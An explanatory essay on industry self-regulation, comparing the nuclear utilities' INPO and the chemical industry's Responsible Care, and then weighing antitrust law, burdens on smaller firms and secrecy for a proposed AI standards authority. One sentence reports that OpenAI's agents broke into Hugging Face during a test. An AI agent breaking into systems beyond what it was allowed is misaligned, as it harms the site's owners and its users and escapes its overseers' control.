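After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities faced an unusually clear common threat, because another accident anywhere might have led the government to close every plant. By the end of the year the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

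INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other utilities. It grades the plant and presents the results at a private meeting of chief executives, so a manager with a poor grade has to face everyone whose business is at risk. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Embarrassment sometimes failed. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors bluntly how badly the company had run the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure depended on the regulator behind it.

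Performance improved a great deal. James Ellis, then INPO's president, testified in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO was not the only cause. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and later changes in ownership also mattered. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that plants sold to independent power companies became no less safe, and safer on some measures. Every operator joined INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members.

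The chemical industry faced a similar crisis after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accidents, but for years the program had no independent inspections or serious penalties.

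Researchers could compare members with other chemical companies, and the results are mixed.

| Study | What it measured | Result for members |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) | Toxic emissions, 1987–1996 | Improved more slowly than non-members |
| Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) | Pollution weighted by toxicity, 1988–2001 | 15.9% higher than at comparable plants |
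| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) | Accidents | 69% less likely |

One explanation is that companies improved where they would suffer the harm themselves. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and damage the whole industry's reputation, whereas the neighbors bear most of the harm from routine pollution. The codes may also have helped polluters look responsible. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to join, and without inspections customers could not tell which members were sincere.

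Michael Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a chemical accident at one company lowered other companies' share prices, but by less after the program began. Members therefore gained some protection from each other's mistakes whether or not they reduced pollution.

AI developers resemble the chemical companies more than the utilities. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's accident could send business to another. They would also find it harder to agree on what went wrong. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The planners of the standards authority felt more urgency afterward, according to 李, but Meta still didn't join. A disaster would probably have the effect of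 Three Mile Island only if it threatened the whole industry's permission to operate.

### When cooperation breaks competition law

Even developers that want a common rule may be legally barred from adopting one. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay new products could be such an agreement. A good motive does not make an unreasonable restraint legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price, although the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public.

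Technical standards are legally safer because they usually help products from different companies work together. But companies can still be punished for abusing the process. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit, and won by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that they could be liable. A body in which a few members hold guaranteed seats faces similar suspicion if it rejects a rival's technology.

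A shared safety body could also hold standards down. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers would be doing much the same if they agreed never to test more than the common minimum.

American companies may jointly ask for a law requiring something they could not legally agree to among themselves. This gives developers another reason to ask Congress for a mandatory pause, besides the fear that rivals would ignore a voluntary one. Without such a law, a charter would be legally safer if it set minimum testing requirements, let each member exceed them, and kept prices and product plans out of the discussions.

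### Smaller firms and users

Common rules that the founders can afford can ruin a smaller competitor. If an audit costs \$5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns \$10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns \$10 million. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's plan on these grounds and called it regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen weigh this objection against safety advocates' worry that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

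A rule that depends on what a model can do would answer much of Sacks's objection, and the planned standards authority would work roughly this way. 李 reports that Meta and most developers of open models would be exempt at first, unless their models reached a capability threshold. But the authority would set that threshold, and some developers of open models fear they will have no say in it. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), who examined proposals from five large companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, also call for governance that includes more than those companies. The charter could give smaller firms elected seats and set audit fees in proportion to revenue.

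Users have a different problem because members may prefer to keep unflattering results private. INPO's reports are confidential, on the theory that utilities will speak more openly in private. A public-interest group sued to see the copies INPO had given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them, so people living near a plant could not learn what grade it had received.

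Secrecy may have helped INPO's inspectors, but a public regulator could read INPO's reports and close a plant. Users of AI would have less protection if the standards authority had no government oversight and kept its findings private. Developers could keep the details of a dangerous flaw confidential and still publish which tests each model had passed. Users or their representatives could also have the right to demand an independent audit.
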